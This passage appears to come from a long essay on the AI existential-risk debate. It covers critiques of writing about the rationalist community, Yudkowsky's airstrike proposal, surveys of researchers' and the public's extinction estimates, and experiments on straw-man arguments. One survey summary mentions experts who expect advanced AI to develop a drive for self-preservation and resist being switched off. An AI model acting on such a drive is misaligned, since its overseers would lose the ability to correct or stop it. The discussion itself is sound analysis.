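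It isn't clear which side's rhetoric matters most. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that enthusiasts share the blame, because talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. *On AI Doom* says that Moreno-Gama published a post about extinction some months before the attack. *AI Existential Risk*, which appeared on a Substack page under his surname, argues from published figures on how fast AI models are improving, and AI companies advertise the same progress. The figures are equally good or bad evidence no matter who cites them.

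### Ian Duncan's essay on the rationalists

The rationalists are an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong, and has its physical centre in Berkeley. Eight days after Coxon's resignation, the software engineer Ian Duncan published a very long account of them, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). His stated reason for writing it is that to judge how serious the warning is, "we need to understand the people who are making it". He says the loudest voices come from this one subculture. Its alumni staff the labs, the safety institutes and the philanthropic organizations, and these institutions now want the public's trust on a question about the survival of the species.

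Duncan opens with a winter ceremony held in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025, with a live band and a choir of 28. Nearly 500 people attended, some of them from organizations that build or try to contain AI. The chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest point the organizer, Raymond Arnold, sat on the edge of the stage and told the room, his voice breaking, that he didn't think they were going to make it.

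Duncan goes on to say that the connections "out from that room" lead to a Harry Potter story that served to recruit members, workshops that former participants describe as coercive, a scheme for breeding smarter children, a breakaway sect with links to six deaths, and an anti-democratic blogger whose ideas reached the vice president's office. Duncan says that numerous sources document all of it.

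They may well do so, and anyone mistreated by members of this community has every right to complain. But following connections outward makes it easy to find strange people. If each of the 500 guests knows 150 people who weren't there, and nine-tenths of those acquaintances are duplicates, 7,500 people are one step from the guests, and many more are two steps away. A determined writer could probably find a sect, a scandal and an opponent of democracy within two steps of any large professional conference.

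The scene a writer chooses also affects how readers see a person. Arnold posts on LessWrong as Raemon, the commenter who took four years to come round to the arguments for AI risk. Both portraits could be accurate, but readers who see only the man on the edge of the stage will think of a preacher, while those who know him only as the commenter will think of somebody slowly weighing evidence.

Duncan's piece is fairer than its title suggests. He says these people are a social scene with overlapping friendships, love affairs and sources of money, not a secret society, and he gives a section to dissent among Yudkowsky's followers. His strongest point, which resembles Karpf's, is that the experts' opinions may not be independent. If ten experts learned a conclusion from one another at the same parties, and then found jobs in organizations with the same funders, their ten opinions could be little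 more evidence than one. Both versions of this argument are much weaker when applied to Hinton and Bengio.

### When a speaker's character is evidence

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the opposite approach to Duncan's. The reviewer acknowledges there is a lot to say about Yudkowsky as a person and about the politics of the AI world, but thinks none of it is worth a reader's time when the question is whether humanity is heading for extinction.

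The right approach depends on whether the listener is relying on testimony or an argument. Testimony is a report the listener accepts because of who gives it, such as an account of a private conversation. An argument consists of premises and steps that other people can examine for themselves.

The weight of a person's testimony depends largely on how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose one researcher would speak out with probability 0.8 if a lab was reckless and 0.1 if it wasn't. Their warning multiplies the odds of recklessness by 8, which takes a listener from even odds to 89%. A more committed researcher might speak out with probability 0.9 if the lab was reckless and 0.8 if it wasn't. Their warning would multiply the odds by only 1.125 and take the same listener to 53%. Money, strong prior beliefs and a record of false statements all affect these probabilities.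 Unusual relationships or singing at a winter ceremony don't, unless somebody can explain how they would make a person more likely to give a false report about a lab.

Coxon's statements were a mixture, so his background matters to some of them and hardly at all to others.

| What Coxon said | How other people could check it | How much his background matters |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI fear it could kill everyone | Hubinger confirmed it publicly, and Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon | Very little |
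| Executives choose milder words for the press | Others who heard the private conversations could confirm or deny it | A great deal, until they do |
| Safety work is inadequate to the pressure on the labs | Outside inspectors could examine the work | Somewhat |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Anyone can examine the forecasts and arguments | Very little, once they have |

The last row is harder than it looks because most people have no time to examine the arguments, and many couldn't judge them if they did, so they decide whom to believe. This is the best defence of Duncan's project. For a voter who will never read Carlsmith's six premises, the case for AI risk is expert testimony, and the experts' independence is part of the evidence. Even so, a scandal could only give that voter less reason to trust the testimony. It couldn't show that AI is safe, and anyone who wanted to know whether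 it is would still have to find experts without the same ties or examine the argument.

A critic can also have contempt for the speakers and still address their argument. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a sceptical essay, says that some of the worried are true believers and "the rest of them are grifters". It then gives what its writer calls the best version of their case. That case holds that developers grow AI systems rather than build them, so nobody can fully understand or predict the systems, and their priorities will therefore differ from ours. It also holds that AI will reach human level and then improve itself, and that people will be unable to stop it when its priorities conflict with theirs.

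The writer also makes two objections to the argument itself, which readers can assess without deciding who is a grifter. The first is that nobody can fully predict road traffic or trace exactly how a search engine produced a result, yet neither threatens to wipe us out. This shows that unpredictable things can be harmless, but traffic doesn't pursue goals. The second is that a group of the best coding agents did badly when they tried to write a C compiler, a standard and well-understood kind of program, which made self-improving AI look far away. That objection dates from early 2026 and looks weaker now, given the progress that Buterin describes.

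### Quoting Yudkowsky on rogue data centres

These rules still allow critics to judge a movement by what its leaders say. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wrote that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a big cluster of AI chips. He also wanted governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange to enforce the halt.

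Opponents who quote this proposal aren't nutpicking. Yudkowsky is one of the most prominent people warning about AI, he made the proposal in a famous magazine, and he clearly meant it seriously. It is among the most alarming proposals from his side, and supporters who complain that critics keep bringing it up are asking for special treatment.

Some critics misquote Yudkowsky. The claim that he "wants people to bomb data centres" leaves out that he was writing about governments enforcing an international agreement, and it makes him sound like an ally of whoever attacked Altman's house. The claim that he "wants a nuclear war" is a straw man, since he proposed accepting a risk of nuclear war to avoid something he considers worse.

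Even an accurate quotation doesn't commit the rest of the worried to his policy. Suppose that a strike would halve the risk of extinction from AI but carry a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. The expected loss from the war is 10% of humanity. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 99% expects the strike to save about 49.5%, and will favour it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects it to save 5%, and will oppose it. The two agree about what the strike would do and about the value of human life, and both count as worried. (The sum ignores future generations, whose inclusion would favour the strike.)

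Critics also have good objections to the proposal as he made it. *AI Doomer Doublethink* argues that nobody could verify a worldwide ban, because creating a superintelligence leaves no trace comparable to the radiation that other countries can detect after a nuclear test. A defender can reply that a data centre big enough for the largest training runs is hard to hide from foreign intelligence services. Who is right depends on how much computing power a dangerous system would need, which could change as training methods improve.

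## What surveys and counts show about which views are typical

Calling someone a fringe voice is a claim about how many people in a particular group agree with them, so it requires a count of views in that group. Near-certainty of extinction could be rare among AI researchers and common among Yudkowsky's readers. A critic who writes "this is what AI researchers think" therefore needs a different survey from one who writes "this is what the doomers think". The largest surveys of experts are of researchers.

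### How likely AI researchers think extinction is

Katja Grace has led four AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest, which ran in 2024 but wasn't published until 2026. The paper calls it the largest survey of its kind at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. According to Alexander, over half of the 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

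Grace describes the method of the 2023 round in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says the other rounds were very similar. Her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading venues, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents got $50, and 15% of those contacted took part. If the team contacted at least as many people in 2024, that round's 1,580 responses would be a response rate of at most about 8%.

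Each participant saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The first asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, the second about humans' inability to control advanced AI causing it, and the third about the next 100 years only. The 2023 medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, apparently in that order. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Grace accepts that researchers' forecasts shift with the wording and differ so much from one another that most must be fairly inaccurate.

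She also warns against shortening the result to "risk of extinction". The question covers permanent disempowerment too, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. A journalist who reports that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of everybody dying makes the finding sound more alarming than it is.

In 2023, between a third and a half of participants put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the question. The rise to over half in 2024 could reflect a change of opinion or a change in who responded. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can hold that policy view whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

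### How common the extreme positions are

The median and the mean together put a ceiling on how many researchers can hold an extreme view. For the first version of the 2023 question, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. At least half of them therefore said 5% or more. Suppose that a share *s* said 90% or more. Even if everyone else in the upper half said exactly 5%, and everyone in the lower half said zero, the mean would be

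0.9*s* + 0.05(0.5 − *s*).

This can't exceed 0.162, so *s* is at most 16%. The same calculation for answers of 50% or more gives a maximum of 30%. The true shares are probably well below these limits, because many people in the upper half will have said 10% or 20% rather than 5%.

The ceilings help put two recent quotations in context. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in Time magazine, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. CBS News (2026) put Hubinger's much lower figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The table lists both alongside the positions at the two ends of the debate.

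| Quoted position | How it compares with the surveyed researchers |
|---|---|
| LeCun: effectively zero | Low answers are common. Half of the researchers said 5% or less in 2023. |
| Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade | Over half said at least 10% in 2024, but for a broader outcome with no deadline. |
| Irving: about 50% | A minority view. At most 30% said 50% or more in 2023. |
| Yampolskiy: 99% | Unusual. At most 16% said 90% or more in 2023. |

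So a critic who presents Yampolskiy's number as the typical researcher's is nutpicking, even though Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who sincerely holds that view. Calling Hubinger's number a fringe view is harder to justify. These comparisons are rough because the people quoted mean different things by "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the word can cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability.

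Very low estimates are harder to measure. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that somebody who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. But she suspects that many of the answers of 0% and 1% stand for something much smaller, so more people may agree with LeCun than the raw percentages suggest.

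Most researchers are hard to assign to a camp. AI Impacts reported that 68% of respondents in the 2023 round thought AI able to outperform people was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. An opponent could quote one of these optimists either as a sceptic of AI risk or as someone who fears catastrophe.

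### Whether worried researchers were likelier to respond

At least 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, so those who did might be unusually worried. Self-selection can produce large differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a very similar question from people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The two groups differed in other ways, including expertise and the date of the survey, but people who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than average.

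Suppose that exactly half of the 2024 respondents gave 10% or more, and that such people were *r* times as likely to respond as everybody else. Their true share among the researchers contacted would then be 1/(1 + *r*). If they were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be a third, and if they were five times as likely, a sixth. For the true share to be 5%, which might count as "fringe", they would have to have been 19 times as likely. Response bias could easily make a minority view look like a small majority, but it would have to be enormous to make a fringe view look that common.

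Grace's best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median risk of 5%, the same as all respondents. Only 10.3% said the topic was a particular interest of theirs, so safety specialists can't have been more than about a tenth of the sample. Few people can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction, since 95% of those who began the survey in 2023 finished it.

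This convincingly supports her point that activists didn't produce the median, but it also makes the median look less impressive. A person who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines and then writes "5%" is guessing. The survey is good evidence that moderate concern is ordinary among AI researchers, but weak evidence that the risk is about 5%.

Some bias remains. In 2023, women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often but gave higher estimates of the risk. Grace knows of a few researchers who refused on principle. The 2024 survey asked non-respondents why they hadn't responded, and two of the twelve who answered objected to what such research might lead to. One disliked advocacy for slowing AI, and the other thought long-term risks were taking attention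 from systemic problems.

Some people who put present harms first, including the critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, side with the researchers who raise that last objection. They complain mainly about priorities, and a survey question about probability can't settle that dispute.

### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London asked respondents an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, less than hype (5.1%), and another 4.0% named the alignment or control of AI.

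The article's subtitle says the survey suggests that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. The survey question doesn't support that conclusion, because it asked what concerned researchers most. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still name misinformation, because it is already happening.

AI Impacts criticizes what appears to be the same survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, for its 4% response rate and for excluding about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending a rival survey, but the low response rate still matters. Even so, correcting for any plausible bias would not turn the 3.4% into a majority.

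Together, the two surveys suggest that a typical researcher thinks an AI catastrophe is possible, perhaps with a probability of 5 or 10%, and mostly worries about other things. Coxon and Yudkowsky are unusual in putting extinction first. A critic can truthfully say so, as long as readers don't take it to mean that other researchers see no danger.

### How many experts believe in the off switch

Experts' probability estimates show little about their reasons. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts whether they agreed with nine statements, so it can show how common particular arguments are. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the sample were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through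 a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

One of the statements was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% of the experts agreed, so the "just unplug it" argument has supporters beyond astrophysicists and former executives. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 2.93, close to neutral, while safety researchers averaged 1.29. Someone worried about AI risk who treats the argument as the sceptics' best may still be weak-manning them, but can't fairly be accused of nutpicking.

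Other sceptical views were about as common, with 43% agreeing that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI and 42% agreeing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The share who think AGI is too far away to worry about has probably fallen since, given what AI has done in mathematics.

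In Field's survey, experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. The survey counted correlations as weak as 0.25 as links between answers, so many experts must sit somewhere between the two camps. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Because these figures add up to 120%, roughly a fifth or more must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but no famous spokesman for either camp expresses both.

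The survey also asked experts how well they knew basic AI safety terms. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 23% and 58%. The paper's abstract wrongly says that just 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. This understates the experts' reported familiarity, since the 21% excludes those who had heard of the term but knew little about it.

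Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. Of the experts who knew about scalable oversight, 15% believed an off switch would work, against 41% of the rest. But only about 25 of the 111 experts (23%) knew about scalable oversight, so the 15% represents about four people, and a good part of the 25 were safety researchers, who know these terms because of their jobs. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Many sceptics haven't read the safety research, but that is a poor explanation of why they disagree.

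### What the American public thinks

Outside the field, pessimism is more common. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults. In that survey, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said the same about AI advancing beyond human control.

The headline is about fear, but YouGov asked about likelihood. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may be very afraid of it and would presumably still answer "not likely". Because the question set no date, someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity in a thousand years could answer "likely" without being worried. The figure for "likely", which combines "somewhat" and "very", therefore doesn't show how concerned people are, and a high figure in a poll about concern wouldn't show that people expect doom. Among people who had used chatbots, 85%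 found them at least somewhat helpful, so expecting the worst from AI in general evidently doesn't stop people from liking the product.

If "likely" means more than even odds, ordinary Americans are more pessimistic than AI researchers, at most 30% of whom put the chance at 50% or more. A critic can reasonably say that the public has misunderstood the experts, but would struggle to argue that only a Berkeley subculture takes extinction seriously.

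### Johnston's count of hostile posts

Surveys measure what people say they believe when asked, which may be quite different from what they say in public. After Coxon's resignation, Johnston tried to count some of these public statements. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected over 10,000 Twitter posts, identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking the evaluator METR.

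Johnston found that versions of these attacks had long existed, and that each spiked right after the resignation. The most active accounts included political groups affiliated with the industry, Andreessen Horowitz (a venture capital firm that funds some of those groups), the White House and the All-In podcast. He also named frequent posters with no known ties to the industry, and a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

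This is useful evidence about who was repeating certain attacks, but it can't show how typical those attacks are of sceptics, because Johnston chose the accounts for making them. A search for hostile phrases will find hostile posts, however many calmer ones people wrote that week. If fifty accounts had written the 10,000 posts, an average of 200 each, a reader who saw the total might overestimate how many people were involved. One of the nine categories, the argument that existing liability law can do the work of new regulation, is an ordinary policy position rather than abuse.

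The spike is also hard to interpret without knowing how much other posting about AI risk rose. If all posts about AI risk increased tenfold that week, a tenfold increase in attacks would leave their share unchanged. Johnston presents the pattern as a sign of a coordinated campaign, but people with the same interests react to the same news at the same time, as Coxon's early supporters did. Johnston is also an advocate, and he has no matching count of how often people worried about AI risk call their critics shills.

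A fairer count would randomly select 400 posts from each side out of all the posts about AI risk in a fixed month, and have people who can't see the author's name record whether each post answers an argument or attacks a person. The margin of error for each side would be about five percentage points. The count is worth doing partly because the results could reflect badly on either side.

### How badly people misjudge their opponents

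Researchers have compared American political parties with what their opponents imagine them to be. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), the political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood asked people to estimate the make-up of the two main parties. On average, respondents thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual (the true figure was about 6%) and 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year (about 2% did). Their estimates were less accurate for the party they opposed, and those most interested in politics made the largest errors.

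*The Perception Gap* (2019), by the non-profit More in Common, did the same for opinions. Democrats and Republicans each thought that about 55% of the other side held extreme views, but the real figure was about 30%. People who followed the news most of the time were much less accurate than people who followed it only now and then. The exact gap depends on which statements the researchers counted as extreme, but the link with news is what the second filter would produce, because people who read more partisan coverage see more of the opponents that editors have picked out.

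The AI dispute may well have a gap like this, but Field's survey can't show one because it asked experts what they believed themselves, not what they thought the other camp believed. To look for a gap, researchers could sort people by their own estimates of the risk, for instance into those who say 10% or more and those who say less than 1%. They would ask the low group how many out of 100 people in the high group put the risk of extinction above 90%, and the high group how many out of 100 people in the low group think an off switch will always work. They would pay for accurate guesses, so that nobody gained by insulting the other side, and then compare the guesses with each group's real answers.

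Respondents should also guess about their own side, because most people are bad at estimating percentages of any kind. Suppose that 15 out of 100 worried people are nearly certain of doom, that sceptics guess 50, and that worried people guess 25. The sceptics are wrong by 35 points, but 10 of those might be ordinary bad guessing, and only the other 25 would count as misjudging an opponent. AI Impacts already gives different questions to randomly chosen groups of its respondents, so it could easily add these questions to its next survey.

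## What experiments show about misrepresenting and understanding opponents

People who misjudge how many of their opponents hold extreme views may also misjudge what those opponents argue. Researchers have tested whether misrepresenting an opponent persuades an audience, whether people can describe the other side's arguments when they have a reason to try, and whether encountering those arguments changes minds. Most of the persuasion experiments used straw men rather than weak men, and few concerned AI, so applying them to the AI risk debate takes some guesswork.

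### Whether straw men persuade

The psychologists Bizer, Kozak and Holterman carried out one of the first such experiments in 2009. According to Younis's *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (2026), they showed people statements by two fictitious political candidates, one of whom either did or didn't use a straw man. Some participants believed the election was in their own state, and others believed it was in a distant one.

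Overall, the straw man made no difference to which candidate participants preferred. It helped the candidate who used it only among people who thought the election was far away. Bizer and his co-authors concluded that straw men work better on people who have little reason to think carefully. In a second experiment, on personality, the straw man worked better on people who like to settle on an opinion quickly, according to Younis's summary. Other researchers have reported that result the other way round, so the finding about distant elections is safer to rely on.

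Listeners with a passing interest in AI are probably more like the people who thought the election was far away, even though an AI catastrophe would affect them as much as anyone.

In *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) ran three experiments with short exchanges in French to measure whether people found a straw man a coherent and proportionate reply and whether they agreed with the speaker who used it. People accepted a straw man more readily when it attacked one of the opponent's arguments than when it attacked the opponent's whole position. They accepted it less readily when the speaker introduced it with *puisque* ("since"), which signals that the speaker is attributing a claim to somebody else.

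Participants also accepted a misrepresentation more readily when it stayed close to what the opponent had explicitly said. In one exchange, a speaker says that having a child brings a lot of expenses. A reply that exaggerates this into financial ruin is more acceptable than one that accuses the speaker of caring only about money.

A weak man goes further in both these directions, since the critic attacks a single argument and may repeat it word for word. If the pattern holds, audiences should find weak men more acceptable than the straw men Schumann and colleagues tested, but their experiments didn't include weak men.

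Even the more acceptable straw men seem to make a speaker less persuasive. Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, reports that participants in this study and a later one always agreed less with a speaker who misrepresented the opponent. In two further experiments, she found that people easily notice that such a speaker disagrees with the opponent. Noticing the distortion is much harder, because the listener has to know what the opponent really said.

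### Straw men from one's own side

In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) tested whether people overlook straw men that favour their own politics. They recruited 20 left-leaning people with a strong interest in politics and showed them 30 exchanges between two speakers. In 20 of these, the second speaker used a straw man that changed the scope of the original claim. For example, one speaker says we should do more to help refugees, and the other answers that we can't let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks.

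Participants rated the quality of each argument from 1 to 10 and were told to ignore their own views. On average, they rated straw men 0.85 points lower than other replies, and right-wing replies 3.66 points lower than left-wing ones. The speaker's side therefore affected ratings about four times as much as whether the reply misrepresented anyone. Left-wing straw men averaged 6.0, while right-wing replies without a straw man averaged 3.1.

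The figure of 0.85 is less certain than it looks. The replies with and without straw men were about different topics, so they may have differed in other ways. Some of the replies without straw men were also unfair, including one that told a supporter of abortion rights not to "use the gender card to justify murder".

When Seremeta and colleagues interviewed participants afterwards about each rating, fewer than half of the explanations for straw men mentioned the distortion. Participants weren't significantly more likely to mention it when it came from the right, although a study of 20 people could easily miss a real difference. Some may have noticed a distortion without mentioning it, but it seems people can mark a reply down without being able to say what is wrong with it.

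In an earlier memory test, the same participants made more mistakes about what the first speaker had said when the question used the straw man's wording. The distortion may have replaced the original in their memories, as happens to the victims in Stevens's examples. However, the right answer to those questions was presumably "no", so a habit of answering "yes" would produce the same mistakes. Seremeta and colleagues concluded that the straw men hadn't affected memory.

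### What misrepresentation does to the speaker's reputation

Younis ran three experiments, with 200 people in each. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities should receive $1,000. In one exchange, the choice was between a charity with low overheads and another that had high overheads but did more good per dollar. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them or didn't mention them, then gave an argument for the other charity. B's own argument was the same in all three versions.

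Each experiment used a seven-point scale to measure a different aspect of speaker B's reply. The table shows how the average score differed from the average when B didn't mention A's arguments.

| What participants judged | B misrepresented A | B restated A accurately |
|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy B was | −0.35 | +0.04 |
| How reasonable B's reply was | −0.67 | +0.07 |
| How persuasive B was | +0.03 | +0.17 |
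| Whether to choose B's charity | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Only the two negative figures are statistically significant. Misrepresenting A made B look less honest and less reasonable, but didn't detectably change how many people B won over. The margin of error for persuasiveness is about a quarter of a point, so a small effect is possible.

Younis suggests that participants chose between the charities based on B's own argument, which never changed, and judged B's treatment of A separately. This might also explain why his results differ from those of Schumann and colleagues, whose participants agreed less with speakers who used straw men. A speaker with a good independent argument may be able to misrepresent an opponent without losing support for the conclusion.

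All of Younis's participants read speaker A's arguments just before B's version, so they could compare the two. Radio listeners may hear only the critic's version of an argument about AI. If half of the participants noticed the distortion, and the drop in trust came entirely from them rating B 0.7 points lower each, the average drop would be 0.07 points in an audience where only one person in ten noticed. A weak man might reduce trust in the critic even less, because a listener who checked the quotation would find it accurate.

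Misrepresentation can also do damage that these ratings don't measure. Younis points out that it may put the target on the defensive, so that they explain what they meant instead of arguing for it. In a five-minute radio slot about AI, that could use up all their time.

### Why accurate restatement didn't help

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, advises critics to restate an opponent's position so clearly and fairly that the opponent would find no fault with it. Both men thought this would make the critic more persuasive, and Younis had expected it to make speaker B seem more trustworthy. But in Younis's experiments, accurate restatement did no better than leaving the opponent's arguments out.

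This is a weak test of Dennett's advice, partly because the restatements weren't very good. Before the main experiments, Younis asked 81 other people how accurately speaker B had represented speaker A. On a 7-point scale where 4 meant "undecided", they gave the misrepresentations an average of 2.54 and the accurate restatements only 4.88. An opponent who was nearly undecided about whether a critic had understood them would find plenty of fault with the restatement.

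Speaker B also restated A's arguments without answering them. Younis cites earlier research in which speakers who mentioned and refuted opposing arguments were more credible and persuasive than speakers who gave only their own side. Speakers who mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them gained nothing. A critic who restates the case for AI risk and then answers it might therefore do better than speaker B.

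Finally, Dennett and Rapoport mostly wanted to persuade the opponent, who they thought would be more likely to listen to a critic who had understood them. Younis's participants were bystanders, so his experiments can't show whether opponents respond this way. The distinction matters for AI because public debates are mostly for bystanders, while a private conversation between a worried researcher and a sceptical one is not.

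### Whether a weak argument spoils a stronger one

Alexander's theory of inoculation is that seeing a bad argument defeated makes people resist a better one later. Psychologists have used the word in a similar sense since the early 1960s, when William McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anybody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He found that people were better at holding on to such a belief when it was attacked if they had already read arguments against it and refutations of them. This worked even when the later attack used different arguments.

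Alexander describes something close to this. Someone who has always assumed, without much thought, that computers won't wipe out humanity holds a belief similar to the ones McGuire studied. Hearing a critic refute a silly argument for AI risk could protect that belief against a serious one. The comparison is weaker for people who have already heard the subject debated, because their beliefs have already been challenged.

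In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) studied the related question of what happens when one speaker gives a strong argument and several weak ones. In one experiment, 153 people read a post by a local politician who wanted to renovate a cultural centre. The strong argument was that new heating and insulation would reduce energy use and air pollution. The weak ones were about an extra window, friendlier lighting in the foyer and broken terrace tiles.

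In another experiment, 172 people read an interview about rerouting a railway line. The strong argument was that passengers would save half an hour, and the weak ones were that the ride would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. The table gives average support for each project on a five-point scale.

| Arguments people saw | Cultural centre | Railway line |
|---|---|---|
| The strong one | 3.88 | 3.75 |
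| The strong one and three weak ones | 4.22 | 3.47 |
| The three weak ones | 3.49 | 2.70 |

Adding weak arguments to the strong one raised support for the cultural centre but lowered it for the railway. Obermaier and Koch think this is because participants didn't find the weak arguments for the cultural centre very weak. The strong argument was rated 0.78 points stronger than the weak ones for the cultural centre and 1.31 points stronger for the railway. In their later experiments, on a swimming pool and a medical check-up, moderately good arguments made a strong one more persuasive and weak arguments made it less so, which fits this explanation.

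The railway result partly supports Ronny Fernandez's suspicion that people judge a claim by the average quality of the arguments for it. But if participants had given all four arguments equal weight, support would have been about

(3.75 + 3 × 2.70) / 4 = 2.96.

The actual figure was 3.47, so the strong argument counted for much more than a quarter of the total. Speakers who add a few poor arguments to a good one seem to weaken their case, but much less than they would if people simply averaged the arguments.

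An opponent who weak-mans a side shows an audience only its weak arguments, so the most useful comparison is between people who saw all four arguments and people who saw only the three weak ones. Leaving out the strong argument lowered support by 0.73 points for the cultural centre and 0.77 for the railway. These drops were almost the same even though adding weak arguments had opposite effects in the two experiments.

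Real weak-manning would probably do more damage than these two experiments found, because the critic also refutes the weak arguments. In the experiments nobody attacked them, and the people who saw only weak arguments didn't see the strong one later. So the results show that leaving out a strong argument does harm, but not whether the harm lasts once people see that argument, which is what Alexander's claim is about.

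### Whether people can state the other side's case

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to measure how well people understand their opponents. He was responding to Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals could explain what conservatives think but not vice versa. Caplan called it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell its written answers from a human's. A liberal passes by giving answers that conservatives can't tell from those of real conservatives. In 2023 the psychologists Brand, Brady and Stafford proposed using the test to measure open-mindedness.

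Michael Yeomans ran a paid imitation game for *The straw man effect* (2022). He asked supporters and opponents of Obamacare, the American health care law, to describe the most common arguments for and against it. He then used language-processing software to look for biases and blind spots in what they wrote.

Participants had only a limited ability to imitate the other side, even with money at stake. They also had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations. Poor imitations can therefore pass a test with human judges, so a high pass rate could mean either that the imitators understand their opponents well or that the judges are easily fooled.

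The imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, even though Democrats and Republicans in More in Common's survey had overestimated how many of their opponents held extreme views. A person can believe that the other side is full of extremists and still write a bland imitation of one, because they don't know the details that make the position convincing to the people who hold it.

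If the same is true of AI, failed imitations would probably be vague rather than outrageous. A sceptic writing as a worried person might say that AI could get out of control without mentioning instrumental convergence, a term unfamiliar to most of the experts in Field's survey. A worried person writing as a sceptic might call the technology overhyped but leave out Pinker's point about observation and experiment.

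Yeomans also found that politically sophisticated people were better than others at describing their own side's arguments, but not the other side's. If this holds for the AI debate, someone who has read about the subject for years may still be a poor guide to what opponents think. An expert who explains their own position fluently could also lead an audience to trust their account of the opposing position too much.

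Passing an ideological Turing test doesn't prove that someone knows the other side's best case. Yeomans asked for the most common arguments, and those may be weak. Over a third of the experts in Field's survey agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Someone worried about AI who wrote this while posing as a sceptic might easily pass, but the argument would be a weak man. Organizers who want to test whether people understand the best arguments have to ask for them and find judges who know them.

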